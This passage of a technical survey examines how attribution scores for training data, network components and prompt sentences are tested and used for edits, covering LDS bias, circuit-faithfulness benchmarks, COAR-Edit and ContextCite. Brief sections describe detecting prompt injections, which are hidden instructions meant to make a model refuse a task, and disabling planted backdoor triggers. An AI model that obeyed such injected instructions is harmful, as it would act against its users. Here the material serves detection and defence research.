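Training data needs a replacement value less, because a dataset with one photograph removed is still an ordinary dataset. *Integrated Influence* (2025) nevertheless uses a baseline, and adds up each example's importance along a path, much as Integrated Gradients does for inputs. In a linear regression on synthetic data, its predictions were about as accurate as those of influence functions when the data had little noise, and more accurate when it had a lot. This experiment doesn't show whether a baseline helps with deep networks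 trained on real data.

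## How can an attribution be tested, and do the tests carry over?

Even when removal has a clear meaning, scores can predict its effects badly. Zhang and colleagues describe three kinds of test that all three fields use. Counterfactual tests compare the scores with the effects of real removals. Task-specific tests use the scores for a job, such as finding mislabelled training examples or pruning a network. In human evaluation, experts or users judge an attribution, which is slow and open to bias. The same attribution can do well on one test and badly on another, so interpreting a result requires knowing what the test can't detect.

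Comparing attribution methods with each other is no substitute for testing them. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six input attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Even close agreement would prove little, because methods that share a wrong assumption can agree on a wrong answer.

### The right order and the wrong size

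The LDS looks only at the order of the predictions. In this invented example, two predictors forecast how four removals will change a margin.

| | True change | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal 1 | −1 | −0.1 | −2 |
| Removal 2 | −2 | −0.2 | −1 |
| Removal 3 | −4 | −0.4 | −5 |
| Removal 4 | −5 | −0.5 | −4 |
| LDS | | 1 | 0.6 |
| Pearson correlation | | 1 | 0.8 |
| Mean squared error | | 9.3 | 1.0 |

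Predictor A underestimates every change by a factor of ten but ranks the changes correctly, so its LDS is 1. Its Pearson correlation is also 1, because uniform scaling doesn't affect it. A's squared error is not much lower than the 11.5 that results from predicting no change.

TRAK and EK-FAC made errors of this kind in MAGIC's tests. Someone looking for photographs to inspect can ignore the scale, but it matters for estimating how many photographs to delete before a prediction changes, because A would suggest deleting about ten times too many. If the error is uniform, one can fit a single scaling factor on some of the test subsets and check it on the rest.

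Squared error depends on the units of the output and includes training noise, and a few outputs with large swings can dominate its average. Dividing each prediction's squared error by the variance of its true outputs removes the dependence on units and keeps those few outputs from dominating, but it doesn't remove the noise.

The LDS is also a poor test of surrogates with interaction terms, such as those from ProxySPEX. It adds up one score per unit, so it tests a summary of the surrogate instead of the surrogate's own predictions. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) therefore also computes the rank correlation between the surrogate's direct predictions and the true outputs.

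With few subsets, the LDS tends to come out too low, and averaging over many test examples doesn't remove this bias. Vary and colleagues correct it with a formula from 1948,

$$\hat\rho_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{(M+1)\,\hat\rho-3\,\hat\tau}{M-2},$$

where $M$ is the number of subsets, $\hat\rho$ is the usual rank correlation, and $\hat\tau$ is the share of pairs of subsets in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The six-unit example that introduced the LDS had five subsets and a score of 0.9. Nine of its ten pairs are in the same order, so $\hat\tau=0.8$ and the corrected score is $(5.4-2.4)/3=1$. The predictor did make a mistake, so 1 is plainly too high for those five subsets. The correction is right only on average over many draws. On CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with the correction were as accurate as 96 without it.

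### Random deletions and chosen ones

Suppose that five of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs are near-copies, and that any one of them is enough to keep a test image's margin at 3. If all five are removed, the margin falls to −1. Suppose also that a surrogate gives each copy a score of zero and is otherwise perfect. If a test deletes a random 1% of the data, all five copies disappear in only about one in ten billion subsets, so the surrogate will pass with an LDS of 1 whether the test uses a hundred subsets or a million. If someone deliberately deletes the five copies, the surrogate predicts no change, but the margin falls by 4.

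Randomly deleting 1% of the training data removes both examples in a given pair only one time in 10,000, compared with one time in four when half the data is deleted. But people who use attributions usually delete the highest-scoring examples rather than random ones, and these often resemble the test image and therefore each other. *GRASP* (2026) describes adding up individual scores as brittle when training text contains duplicates and clusters of related material, and adds a term for interactions between examples.

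Success on random deletions can still carry over to chosen ones. The CIFAR-10 datamodels did well on both, but Ilyas and colleagues had fitted them to random halves of the training set, in which many pairs of examples were missing together. Chosen deletions also have larger effects, so training noise matters less and correlations can be high even if the predictions are somewhat inaccurate.

The usual test with chosen deletions removes the top-scored units and measures the effect. One version, which *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) calls the brittleness test, counts how many top-scored examples must be deleted to flip a prediction. This catches methods whose highest scores are wrong, but not methods that miss important units. The surrogate in the example would never rank the five copies at the top, so the test would not reveal that deleting them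 flips the prediction unless another method found them.

Large removals can also make a crude ranking look good. If a method gives high scores to every photograph of a horse, deleting its top choices will hurt a horse prediction no matter which horses they show. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) limits this advantage by letting every method choose only from photographs of the test image's class.

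In one of its tests, *LoRIF* (2026) picks 50 training examples at random before computing any scores, so the scores can't affect the selection. It then retrains with each example left out, one at a time. Because single examples have small effects, it repeats this for 50 random seeds, which takes $50\times(1+50)=2{,}550$ training runs in total. Runs with the same seed share their initial parameters and data order. The same test for 50 sentences of a prompt would take 51 forward passes.

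*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) notes that counterfactual tests of data attribution typically require hundreds or thousands of retrainings, which is too much computation for tuning a method in practice. Tests such as finding mislabelled examples usually take less computation but test an attribution only partially. For example, mislabelled photographs often have unusually high loss, so one can find many of them without knowing which predictions they affect.

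### Planted causes and controls

One can also test an attribution by putting a known cause into the data, the prompt or the model and checking whether the scores identify it. For training data, *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* uses CIFAR-10 photographs with a 3×3 black-and-white pattern in one corner. For a prompt, one can insert a sentence with an invented fact and ask about it. For components, researchers train a small network to perform a computation they specified in advance.

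A planted cause is usually stronger and simpler than whatever drives ordinary predictions, so a method that finds it may not find the causes of ordinary predictions. The model also may not use the planted cause. If it already classifies the test image by other means, a method that correctly gives the planted cause a low score will fail the test.

Controls check that meaningless scores do badly. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones and recomputed its input attributions. Scores that hardly change can't reflect what the network learned. Zhang and colleagues cite this work as evidence that gradient-based input scores sometimes do no better than random baselines. A wrong score can still pass this test, because any score that depends heavily enough on the parameters will change.

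The check extends easily to components, and to data methods that use the model's gradients. If an untrained network gives a training photograph the same score as the trained one, the score probably reflects how similar the images are. For components, *MechRL* (2026) also compares each selected subnetwork with a random one of the same size. It then compares the subnetwork with components that human analysts had already identified, which is similar to a planted-cause test, and tests whether removing the subnetwork from the full model destroys the behaviour.

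### Known origin and confirmed effect

*From Behavior to Provenance* (Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) examines the difference between containing a cause and having an effect. It studies tabular foundation models, which read some labelled rows of a table and predict the labels of other rows. These models learn mostly from artificial tables, so a researcher can know exactly how every training example was generated.

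Bouadi and colleagues generated a fixed collection of 5,000 classification tasks. For every task, the generator recorded the underlying structure and any missing values, confounding, distribution shift or shortcuts (features that predict the label for a spurious reason). They trained a small model on these tasks alone and evaluated it on 22 real datasets using ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Each time they removed tasks from the collection, they retrained the model from scratch with the same number of updates.

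Removing the 5% of tasks with the highest influence-function scores lowered the average ROC-AUC by 0.013. Removing a random 5% lowered it by 0.002, with a standard deviation of 0.004 over four runs, and removing the lowest-scored 5% raised it by 0.003. Removing 10% lowered it by 0.012 for top-scored tasks and 0.004 for random ones. Doubling the number of top-scored tasks removed did not lower ROC-AUC further, which may reflect redundancy or noise.

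They then checked whether high scores went to the expected source. For a test in which shortcuts mattered, they compared the share of shortcut tasks among the top-scored 5% with the share in the whole collection. They also compared the damage from removing top-scored shortcut tasks with the damage from removing the same number of shortcut tasks chosen at random.

| Method | Shortcut tasks in the top 5%, relative to the whole collection | Extra loss of ROC-AUC from removing top-scored instead of random shortcut tasks |
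|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 1.60 times | 0.030 |
| TracIn | 1.81 times | 0.023 |
| TRAK | 1.10 times | 0.008 |
| Similarity of internal representations | 1.00 times | −0.002 |

TracIn was best at identifying tasks that contain shortcuts, and influence functions were best at identifying tasks whose removal harmed the model. Bouadi and colleagues conclude that the two tests measure different things. Their reasoning is sound, since a task can contain a shortcut and still teach the model only what it also learns from other tasks. But the evidence that the ranking reverses is thin, because only the top two methods swap places, and the difference of 0.007 between them is less than twice the standard deviation of random removals in the overall test.

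The same distinction applies to components and prompts. If a sentence in the prompt contains the answer, it is the expected source, but the model may have given the same answer without it. Checking this takes one forward pass with the sentence removed, whereas the test here takes a full training run for each set of tasks.

### What a component benchmark measures

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, on which MAttr has the highest score, comes from Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*. The top-scored components and connections that it keeps are called a circuit, and activations from a changed prompt replace the rest. If $K_k$ is the circuit that makes up a fraction $k$ of the network, its faithfulness is

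$$f(K_k)=\frac{F(K_k)-F(\varnothing)}{F(N)-F(\varnothing)} .$$

Here $F$ is the difference in logits between the right answer and the answer to the changed prompt. Faithfulness is 0 with everything replaced and 1 for the intact network. The benchmark combines the values at ten sizes into two measures:

$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(K_k)\,dk,\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(K_k)|\,dk .$$

A high CPR means that the circuits strongly favour the right answer, while a CMD near 0 means that they favour it about as strongly as the intact network does.

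These measures use the same kind of set function as the LDS, but they evaluate it on different subsets.

| | LDS | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsets | random, all the same size | top-scoring, ten sizes | top-scoring, ten sizes |
| Best result | 1 | no upper limit | 0 |
| Role of the scores | predict the output | choose the subset | choose the subset |

CPR and CMD do not require a method to predict anything. This would hardly matter if $F$ were linear, because correct scores would predict every subset and also pick the best subset of each size. When $F$ has interactions, a method can pick good circuits and still predict random ablations badly, or the reverse.

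CPR and CMD can also conflict. Their definitions imply that CMD is at least $|1-\text{CPR}|$. Arora and colleagues found circuits with an average CPR of 5.6, so the average CMD of those circuits must be at least 4.6, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. MAttr did what CPR rewards, so the high CMD isn't a fault in the method.

In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report on a competition based on the benchmark, in which an entry combining several scoring methods got a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03 on GPT-2's name task. A single series of circuits with a CPR of 2.43 would have a CMD of at least 1.43, so the entry must have used different circuits for the two measures, for example by selecting on signed scores for CPR and on absolute scores for CMD.

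*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) identifies a further problem with CMD. A method that correctly finds components working against the right answer will include them in its circuits because their absolute scores are high. These components then lower the circuits' faithfulness, which worsens the method's CMD.

CMD, like CPR, mostly reflects large circuits. Circuit sizes from 0.1% to 10% cover a tenth of the range over which the area is computed, and the step from 50% to 100% covers half. Arora and colleagues note that a random ordering gets a CPR of about 0.25 simply because its faithfulness rises from 0 to 1 in that last step. The same calculation gives a CMD of 0.75, close to the 0.68 to 0.75 that Mueller and colleagues measured for random circuits.

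The benchmark also has a planted-cause test, which uses a small network trained to solve the name task with a known circuit. Each method's result is the probability that it scores a true connection above a false one. Patching every connection separately, which gives exact individual effects, did worst at 0.28. Random scores got 0.44, and a gradient approximation of the same patching got 0.73. On GPT-2, though, exact patching had the lowest CMD of any method, at 0.02.

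Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons for the erratic results of exact patching. They ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and the effects of individual connections may not predict what happens when many are removed together. The two results come from different networks as well as different tests, so comparing them doesn't show which test is at fault, but relying on either result alone would be unwise.

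### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare two tests on the same networks. They took pairs of equally large circuits found by the same search method and measured how closely each circuit's output probabilities matched the intact model's, a common definition of faithfulness. On separate prompts, they counted how often each circuit gave the same answer as the intact model or, for one task, a correct answer. In both tests, they replaced all activations outside the circuit with activations from other prompts.

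For language models, the circuit that scored higher on faithfulness gave worse answers in 13.2 to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method. The difference was usually small, averaging 0.9 to 2 percentage points. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance, since each test used only 100 prompts.

The choice of replacement value mattered far more. One task asks for the end year of an event, which must be later than its start year. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits made by editing a known circuit for this task. When they replaced activations with those from other prompts, the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 4.4% of pairs. When they used zeros instead, the share rose to 53.4%, and the higher-scoring circuit then did 25.5 percentage points worse on average.

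To test why this happens, they took 100 reversals that persisted on new prompts and restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits, trying up to 50 combinations per case. In 96 cases, they found a combination that gave the better circuit the higher faithfulness score, on new prompts as well. In 60 of these, restoring signals at about 5% of the places where they enter was enough. Because the search could pick whichever combination worked, the 96% overstates how easily one could fix a given case. The result does show that a circuit's rank can depend on a few signals from outside it. The answer-matching test isn't ground truth either, because it also runs the circuit with the rest of the network replaced.

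*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) proposes a stricter requirement. Every set that contains all the components identified as important should reproduce the intact model's output, whichever unimportant components are missing. With 100 unimportant components there are $2^{100}$ such sets, so the method samples them at random. This sampling has the same weakness as other random subsets, which rarely contain any particular combination.

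### Is prediction explanation?

A critic can still object that a surrogate explains nothing even if it passes all these tests, and a theorem lends the objection some weight. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask what someone learns from an explanation of a single prediction. Initially, the model could be any function in some class $\mathcal F$. Learning its prediction at a point $x_0$ rules out the functions that give a different value there, and learning the explanation rules out those that would have a different explanation. They call the explanation informative only if the remaining functions form a less complex class. They use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a class can fit random labels.

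By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if we know only that the model is differentiable. Intuitively, we can take any function with the right prediction at $x_0$ and bend it in a tiny region around that point to give it the reported gradient, without changing it elsewhere. A loan applicant might be told that a higher income would raise their score, even though the score falls again as soon as income rises by one euro. Günther and colleagues prove a similar result for SHAP (Shapley-value explanations) on decision trees of unlimited depth.

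Explanations become informative if the function is known to be simple, for example a shallow tree or a function with small gradients and little curvature. They also become informative if they are guaranteed to hold throughout a region around the point.

The theorem is about functions of ordinary inputs, but untested attribution scores have a similar limitation. For a prompt with 98 sentences, the leave-one-out effects and the original output fix 99 values of the set function and leave the other $2^{98}-99$ undetermined. Testing the scores on fresh random subsets narrows the possibilities. If a linear surrogate explains 90% of the variance on those subsets, interactions can account for at most about 10%, apart from sampling error. This is a weaker version of the regional guarantee because it holds only on average and only for the sampled distribution. It also covers only one prompt, and the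 scores for the next prompt could be completely different.

A separate objection comes from mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define in *Understanding AI from the Inside* as the study of a model's internal mechanisms rather than its outputs alone. On this view, a score for each of GPT-2's name movers is at best a starting point. The scores may predict what happens when these heads are removed, but they don't show that the heads copy a name from the prompt. Two networks could even compute the same set function in different ways.

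Testing a prediction can at least show that it is wrong, while a persuasive explanation of what a component does may have no testable consequences. Barez and colleagues themselves cite recent calls for interpretability claims to be falsifiable and reproducible.

A claim about how a computation works can also yield predictions, so the two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. Another part of MIB tests whether a language model adds numbers by carrying a one. For 17 + 25, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. If the researcher replaces the activations that supposedly represent the carry with those from 30 + 47, where the carry is 0, the model should answer 32. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best method Mueller and colleagues tried produced the predicted answer 65% of the time in its best layer and 54% on average across layers. For the position of the correct option in multiple-choice questions,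 the best layer reached 84%.

Such a test is much stricter than the LDS because it specifies which answer should appear. An account of a mechanism is wrong if it implies the wrong effects of removal, so predicting those effects seems necessary for a good account. It doesn't seem sufficient, because a surrogate may predict them correctly without showing how the network produces them.

Tests of this kind also can't establish a feature's causal effect in the world, which Sarpong and Commey distinguish from its effect on a prediction. Replacing an applicant's income in the input shows how the loan model responds, but not what would happen if the applicant earned more, because their savings and debts would change as well.

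### A protocol for all three kinds

The following steps work for training data, components and inputs unless marked otherwise.

1. Before computing scores, write down the units, the meaning of removal, the output function, and whether the scores should describe one model or an average over training runs. Also decide how many units somebody might actually remove.
2. Draw fresh random subsets of that size and compare predictions with true outputs. Report both the LDS and the squared error divided by the variance of the outputs. For a prompt or a set of components, 100 subsets take 100 forward passes, so one can test every prediction that matters. For training data, 32 subsets with two runs each take 64 training runs, which serve all test examples.
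3. Run the same comparison with shuffled scores and with scores from a network with random parameters. If either does nearly as well, the test is too easy.
4. Remove the top-scored units in groups of several sizes, and compare the measured effects with the predicted ones. Do the same for random groups and for groups chosen by a simple rival, such as similarity to the test example. For training data, a few test examples will have to do, because every group needs its own retraining.
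5. Plant a known cause, both as a single copy and as two. Confirm by removal that the model uses it before checking its scores. For components, this means training a special network, so an existing benchmark is more practical.
6. *Components and inputs only:* remove the top-scored unit and measure all the others again, to find copies and backups.
7. *Components and inputs only:* repeat steps 2 and 4 with a different replacement value. If the ranking changes a lot, the scores depend heavily on the replacement.

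## Do accurate predictions lead to useful interventions?

Most people who compute attribution scores want to change a model's behavior, for example by deleting the photographs that cause an error or switching off the filters that respond to a planted trigger. Shah and colleagues point out that this inverts the attribution problem, because it requires finding a removal that produces a wanted effect rather than predicting the effect of a given removal.

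A linear surrogate makes the search easy. There are about $10^{59}$ ways to choose 25 filters from a network of 2,306, but the best choice under the surrogate is the 25 with the highest scores to lower the output, or the 25 with the lowest scores to raise it.

### Why a search finds the surrogate's mistakes

A surrogate can predict the effects of random removals accurately and still mislead someone who uses it to choose what to remove, because selecting units by their scores favours those whose scores are wrong in the desired direction. Suppose a network has 1,000 components, none of which has any effect, and their estimated scores are noise with a standard deviation of 1. For ten components picked at random, the predicted effect is zero on average, which is correct. For the ten with the highest scores, the predicted effect is about 26, but the true effect is still zero.

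Usually some of the effects are real. Let $w_i$ be the true effect of unit $i$ and $\hat w_i$ its estimated score. If the true effects have variance $s^2$, the errors have variance $e^2$, and both are normally distributed around zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}[w_i\mid \hat w_i]=\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\,\hat w_i .$$

With equal variances, the chosen removal has on average half the effect that the surrogate predicts. The search is still useful because the ranking is the best available guess. A LASSO penalty partly corrects the overestimate by shrinking the scores.

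More samples reduce this kind of error, but not the errors caused by interactions between the chosen units. The safest approach is to use the surrogate to choose which units to remove, remove them, and measure the result on examples that weren't used to make the choice.

### Editing a classifier by switching off filters

COAR-Edit, the editing method of Shah and colleagues, needs a set of target examples $S_T$, whose outputs should change, and a set of reference examples $S_R$, whose outputs should stay the same. It has three steps:

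1. Compute COAR scores $w_i^{(z)}$ for every example $z$ in both sets.
2. For each component $i$, compare its average score $\mu_i$ on the two sets, taking into account the variance $\sigma_i^2$ of its scores within each set:

$$\tau_i=\frac{\mu_i(S_T)-\mu_i(S_R)}{\sqrt{\dfrac{\sigma_i^2(S_T)}{|S_T|}+\dfrac{\sigma_i^2(S_R)}{|S_R|}}} .$$

3. To raise the outputs on the target examples, ablate the $k$ components with the most negative $\tau_i$. To lower them, ablate those with the most positive. The user sets $k$, for example by cross-validation.

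This is the statistic of a two-sample t-test. Suppose a filter's scores average −0.3 on 25 target images and 0 on 100 reference images, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both sets. Its $\tau$ is −2.7. If the standard deviation were 1, $\tau$ would be only −1.3, so the method is more likely to select filters with consistent scores.

The statistic $\tau$ measures a difference, so it can't guarantee that the reference outputs stay the same. A filter that averages −1 on the targets and +1 on the references gets a very negative $\tau$, but ablating it would lower the reference outputs. One therefore has to test the edited model on other data, as Shah and colleagues did.

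| Goal | Components ablated | Accuracy before and after | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget the ImageNet class "chain-link fence" | 8 of 22,720 | 66% to 20% on that class | overall accuracy preserved |
| Help the worst-served group in Waterbirds (bird photographs) | 210 of 22,720 | 64% to 83% on that group | average accuracy preserved |
| Help the worst-served group in CelebA (celebrity faces) | 26 of 22,720 | 47% to 85% on that group | test accuracy down 5 points |
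| Disable a planted trigger in a CIFAR-10 network | 25 of 2,306 | 37% to 84% on images with the trigger | at most 1 point on images without it |
| Resist misleading words written on objects | 300 of about 83,000 | 51% to 89% with synthetic text, 54% to 86% with real text | accuracy on clean images preserved |

These edits needed few examples. Shah and colleagues used 20 training images from each group for Waterbirds and CelebA, and ten pairs of images with and without the trigger for the planted trigger. The edit against misleading words also worked on photographs of real text, which is encouraging because they chose the components using synthetic text.

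They also edited an ImageNet network to correct single mistakes. Ablating three filters changed one prediction from "keyboard" to the correct "ballpoint pen". They could correct every misclassified image in the validation set this way, and the median drop in overall accuracy was at most 0.2%. Each correction was a separate edit, so this doesn't mean one network could get all the images right.

Shah and colleagues used COAR-Edit to test whether COAR scores are useful in practice and whether large models can be edited without gradients. The results support answering yes to both questions. They do not claim that COAR-Edit is a state-of-the-art editing method, and they say that ablation is probably not the most effective way to edit a model. Because they report the outcome of each edit without the predicted change, the results don't show how accurate the surrogate was for the chosen ablations.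 The user can adjust $k$ until an edit works, so success requires a good ranking of the top components but not an accurate prediction of the edit's effect.

### Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

The best-known evidence against using localization to guide edits is *Does Localization Inform Editing?* by Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023). They studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, completes correctly. They located each fact by causal tracing, corrupting the subject's name with noise and restoring a few neighbouring layers at a time. They then edited the facts with ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP layer. An edit might make the model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden.

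If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, edits should work best in layers with large tracing effects. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

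Part of this may be a ceiling effect. ROME's average success was above 96% in every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But they also tried four other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and three other editing methods. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance in editing success on average, which left room for tracing to help, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

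Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to do so, which would allow an edit in one layer to override information from another. They conclude that tracing shows where information about a fact is present during a forward pass, which may not be the best place to write a new fact.

This is consistent with the COAR-Edit results. COAR's scores are fitted to ablations, and COAR-Edit also works by ablation, so the scores predict the same kind of change that the user will make. Causal tracing, by contrast, measures the effect of restoring activations, which is a different change from ROME's rewriting of weights. Shah and colleagues cite their edits as evidence that localization helps, but the edits mainly support the narrower claim that scores fitted to ablations help in choosing ablations.

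A successful edit is also weak evidence that the behaviour is located where the edit was made. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) repeated an experiment that made a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by changing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. The original method picks the heads whose activations best separate true answers from false ones, then adds a fixed vector to each. With that method, the selected heads did far better than random ones. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, random sets often did just as well. They then edited 24 random heads one at a time, and five of these edits worked as well as fine-tuning across all the layers.

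Trained edits work almost anywhere, perhaps because they can be adjusted in so many ways. Setting a filter to zero leaves nothing to adjust, so random ablations are much less likely to succeed by chance. Concluding that a trigger is located in 25 particular filters would still require checking whether other sets of 25 work equally well.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that causal tracing tends to pick out components that extract a fact for the answer instead of those that look it up, which makes the resulting edits less robust. If this is right, the problem is with causal tracing, and better localization could still help.

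In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained language models on the personal details of invented people. They allowed each group of profiles to change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights, so they knew where each group was stored. They then used three existing methods to make the models forget some of the profiles, and measured how well the resulting weight changes distinguished the weights that stored those profiles from the rest. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best method scored 0.515, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

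When they also gave a simple gradient method the true location, it erased the addresses slightly better than the best of the three, and fewer addresses came back after further training on other profiles. For numerical details such as phone numbers, the best existing method resisted this retraining as well as the gradient method did. Knowing the location can therefore help, at least in a model built to have one. Ordinary training may spread a fact so widely that it has no compact location.

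*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) reports mixed results for localized weight editing. In one model, training only the layers its analysis identified meant adjusting 3.3 million parameters instead of 15 million, and did less damage to what the model should retain. The researchers also wrote down two rules for predicting when such editing would work, but both failed when tested on other families of models.

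Testing a weak intervention may be a better guide to whether a strong one will work than localizing the answer in the model. In *Predictive Memory Localization*, Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026) steered language models by adding a vector to the activations of one layer. They called an intervention clean if it shifted the model towards or away from a chosen answer, as intended, without damaging related knowledge or general ability. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, they predicted whether a strong intervention would be clean from the model's initial confidence and basic details of the question and method, with a ROC-AUC of 0.67. Adding measures of how well they had localized the answer left this at 0.67, but adding the measured effects of a weak intervention raised it to 0.78.

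However, clean results were rare. In the main experiment, the best type of vector produced a clean result in 12.3% of cases, compared with 8.9% for random vectors. These results were only shifts in probability between two fixed answers, and the steering did not reliably correct what the model wrote. Still, the comparison suggests that COAR's scores are more useful for editing than many other localization results because they come from measuring the kind of intervention that the editor will use.

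### Using ContextCite to change the prompt

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested three uses of ContextCite scores. For one, they checked a statement by giving Llama-3-8B only the highest-scoring sentences and asking whether the statement followed from them. They used the model's probability of answering "yes" as a measure of confidence. On 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, Hotpot QA and Natural Questions, this measure separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better than asking the same question with the whole prompt did. The researchers show the size of the improvement only in graphs.

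They also used the scores to improve answers. The model first answered with the full prompt, then again with only the highest-scoring sentences. This raised the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, when they selected between 2 and 16 sentences on Hotpot QA and between 8 and 128 on Natural Questions. On Hotpot QA, they kept the whole of each short document that contained a selected sentence. Again, the exact gains appear only in graphs.

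Pruning helps, which is surprising because the scores identify the sentences that led to the original answer, even when that answer was wrong. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes finds the right sentences but misinterprets them because of irrelevant text. Pruning can fix that problem, but it can't help if the model relied on the wrong sentences.

ContextCite's surrogate predicts the probability of the original answer, but a user who prunes the context wants a better answer. When pruning corrects a mistake, the original answer has become less likely even though its highest-scoring sentences remain. The improvement is therefore evidence that the scores identify relevant sentences, but not that the surrogate predicts the effect of pruning. Pruning also keeps only a few sentences, far fewer than the random halves of the context on which Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted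 the surrogate.

Their third use was to find prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document for the model to follow. The prompts contained three kinds of attack.

| Attack | Model | Cases | Injection ranked first | Injection in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | Phi-3-mini | 20 | 90% | 100% |
| Optimised separately for each article | Phi-3-mini | 22 | 85% | 85% |
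| One optimised wrapper for many instructions | Llama-3-8B | 91 | 99% | 100% |

Cohen-Wang and colleagues report an overall figure of more than 95%. That matches the pooled cases, most of which come from the last row, but it overstates the results for Phi-3-mini. For both kinds of optimised attack, they included only successful attempts, which makes the task easier than screening every document.

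One of ContextCite's failures may have been a correct attribution. The attack was supposed to make the model refuse to summarise an article about a town in New York, but ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. The model also refused when the article didn't contain the attack, so that sentence may well have caused the refusal.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues flag the suspicious sentences for a person to inspect. They don't delete these sentences and check whether the model then answers normally, although that would take only one new response per prompt.

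### Removing training examples to flip a prediction

The researchers who built the CIFAR-10 datamodels used them to ask how few photographs they could remove to make a network misclassify a given test image. They searched with the surrogate and checked by retraining:

1. Remove the $k$ highest-scoring photographs, for $k$ = 10, 20, 40 and so on up to 1,280.
2. Retrain 20 networks after each removal and average their margins on the test image.
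3. Interpolate between these averages to estimate the $k$ at which the margin reaches zero.
4. Add 20% to this number as a safety margin, then retrain again to check that the networks now get the image wrong on average.

For about half of 300 test images, removing 250 or fewer training photographs (at most 0.5% of the training set) was enough to flip the model's prediction. For a fifth of the images, removing fewer than 40 was enough. When the same search used gradient-based influence scores or visual similarity instead, even the best alternative had to remove more than 600 photographs per image to flip the predictions for a fifth of the images.

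In the final check, the networks misclassified 67% of the test images when the estimated $k$ photographs were removed. Removing 20% more as a safety margin raised this to 92%. It is unsurprising that the first figure is well below 100%, because the average margin should be close to zero at the estimated crossing point, so small errors decide the result.

The scores also helped with a different intervention, in which the researchers mislabelled the highest-scoring photographs instead of removing them. For half of the test images, mislabelling 35 photographs was enough to flip the prediction. One would expect mislabelling to need fewer photographs than removal, because a wrong label teaches the network something false, while removal only takes information away.

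It is harder to improve a model by choosing its training data. In the 2026 experiment on tabular models described earlier, Bouadi and colleagues removed the lowest-scored tasks and retrained, but the gain was smaller than the standard deviation between random removals. The influence scores clearly helped find data that the model needed, but the evidence that they found harmful data is weak.

Unlearning should ideally produce the model that training would have produced without the unwanted data, which is a stricter goal than flipping one prediction. The natural check is to compare the edited model with one retrained without that data, but neither unlearning experiment above did this. COAR-Edit lowered accuracy on chain-link fences to 20%, whereas a network trained without any fence images would almost never give that label. Boglioni and colleagues measured what their models still revealed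 and which weights had changed, but did not train a model without the profiles.

### How often did the chosen removal do what the surrogate predicted?

| | Chosen removal | Result | Compared with the surrogate's prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | photographs chosen to flip a test image | flipped 67% of 300 images, or 92% with the safety margin | partly |
| Components | filters chosen to correct a misclassified image | corrected every validation image, in separate edits | no |
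| Inputs | sentence with the highest score in a poisoned prompt | was the injection in 85 to 99% of cases | no, since nobody deleted it |

The percentages measure different things, so comparing them can't establish which kind of attribution is best for interventions. The figures for training data also don't test the surrogate alone, because the researchers retrained models to decide how many photographs to remove. They also tried estimating this number without extra retraining, by adding up the highest scores until the total exceeded the test image's average margin. These estimates correlated strongly with the numbers from the full search, but the correlation doesn't measure how often removing the photographs selected this way would have flipped the prediction.

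Datamodels have further support from the 0.98 rank correlation, described earlier, between predicted and actual changes in margin across many chosen removals. There is no equivalent figure for COAR-Edit's chosen ablations or for deleting the injections that ContextCite found.

A researcher could easily test whether the chosen removals have their predicted effects. For each prompt or misclassified image, they would choose the removal, record the predicted output, and run the model once with the removal applied. Plotting actual changes against predicted ones would also show how much the search had favored removals whose effects the surrogate overestimated. If the slope were 0.5, the chosen removals would have only half the predicted effect. But for training data, each point would require retraining the model.

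## What can be learned by combining data, components and inputs?

Each edit in the previous section dealt with one kind of unit. COAR-Edit found 25 filters to switch off in a CIFAR-10 network with a planted trigger, but it couldn't identify the training photographs that had made those filters matter. Datamodels could, but they couldn't find the filters. Linking the photographs to the filters requires a counterfactual that changes both.

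### One function of three sets

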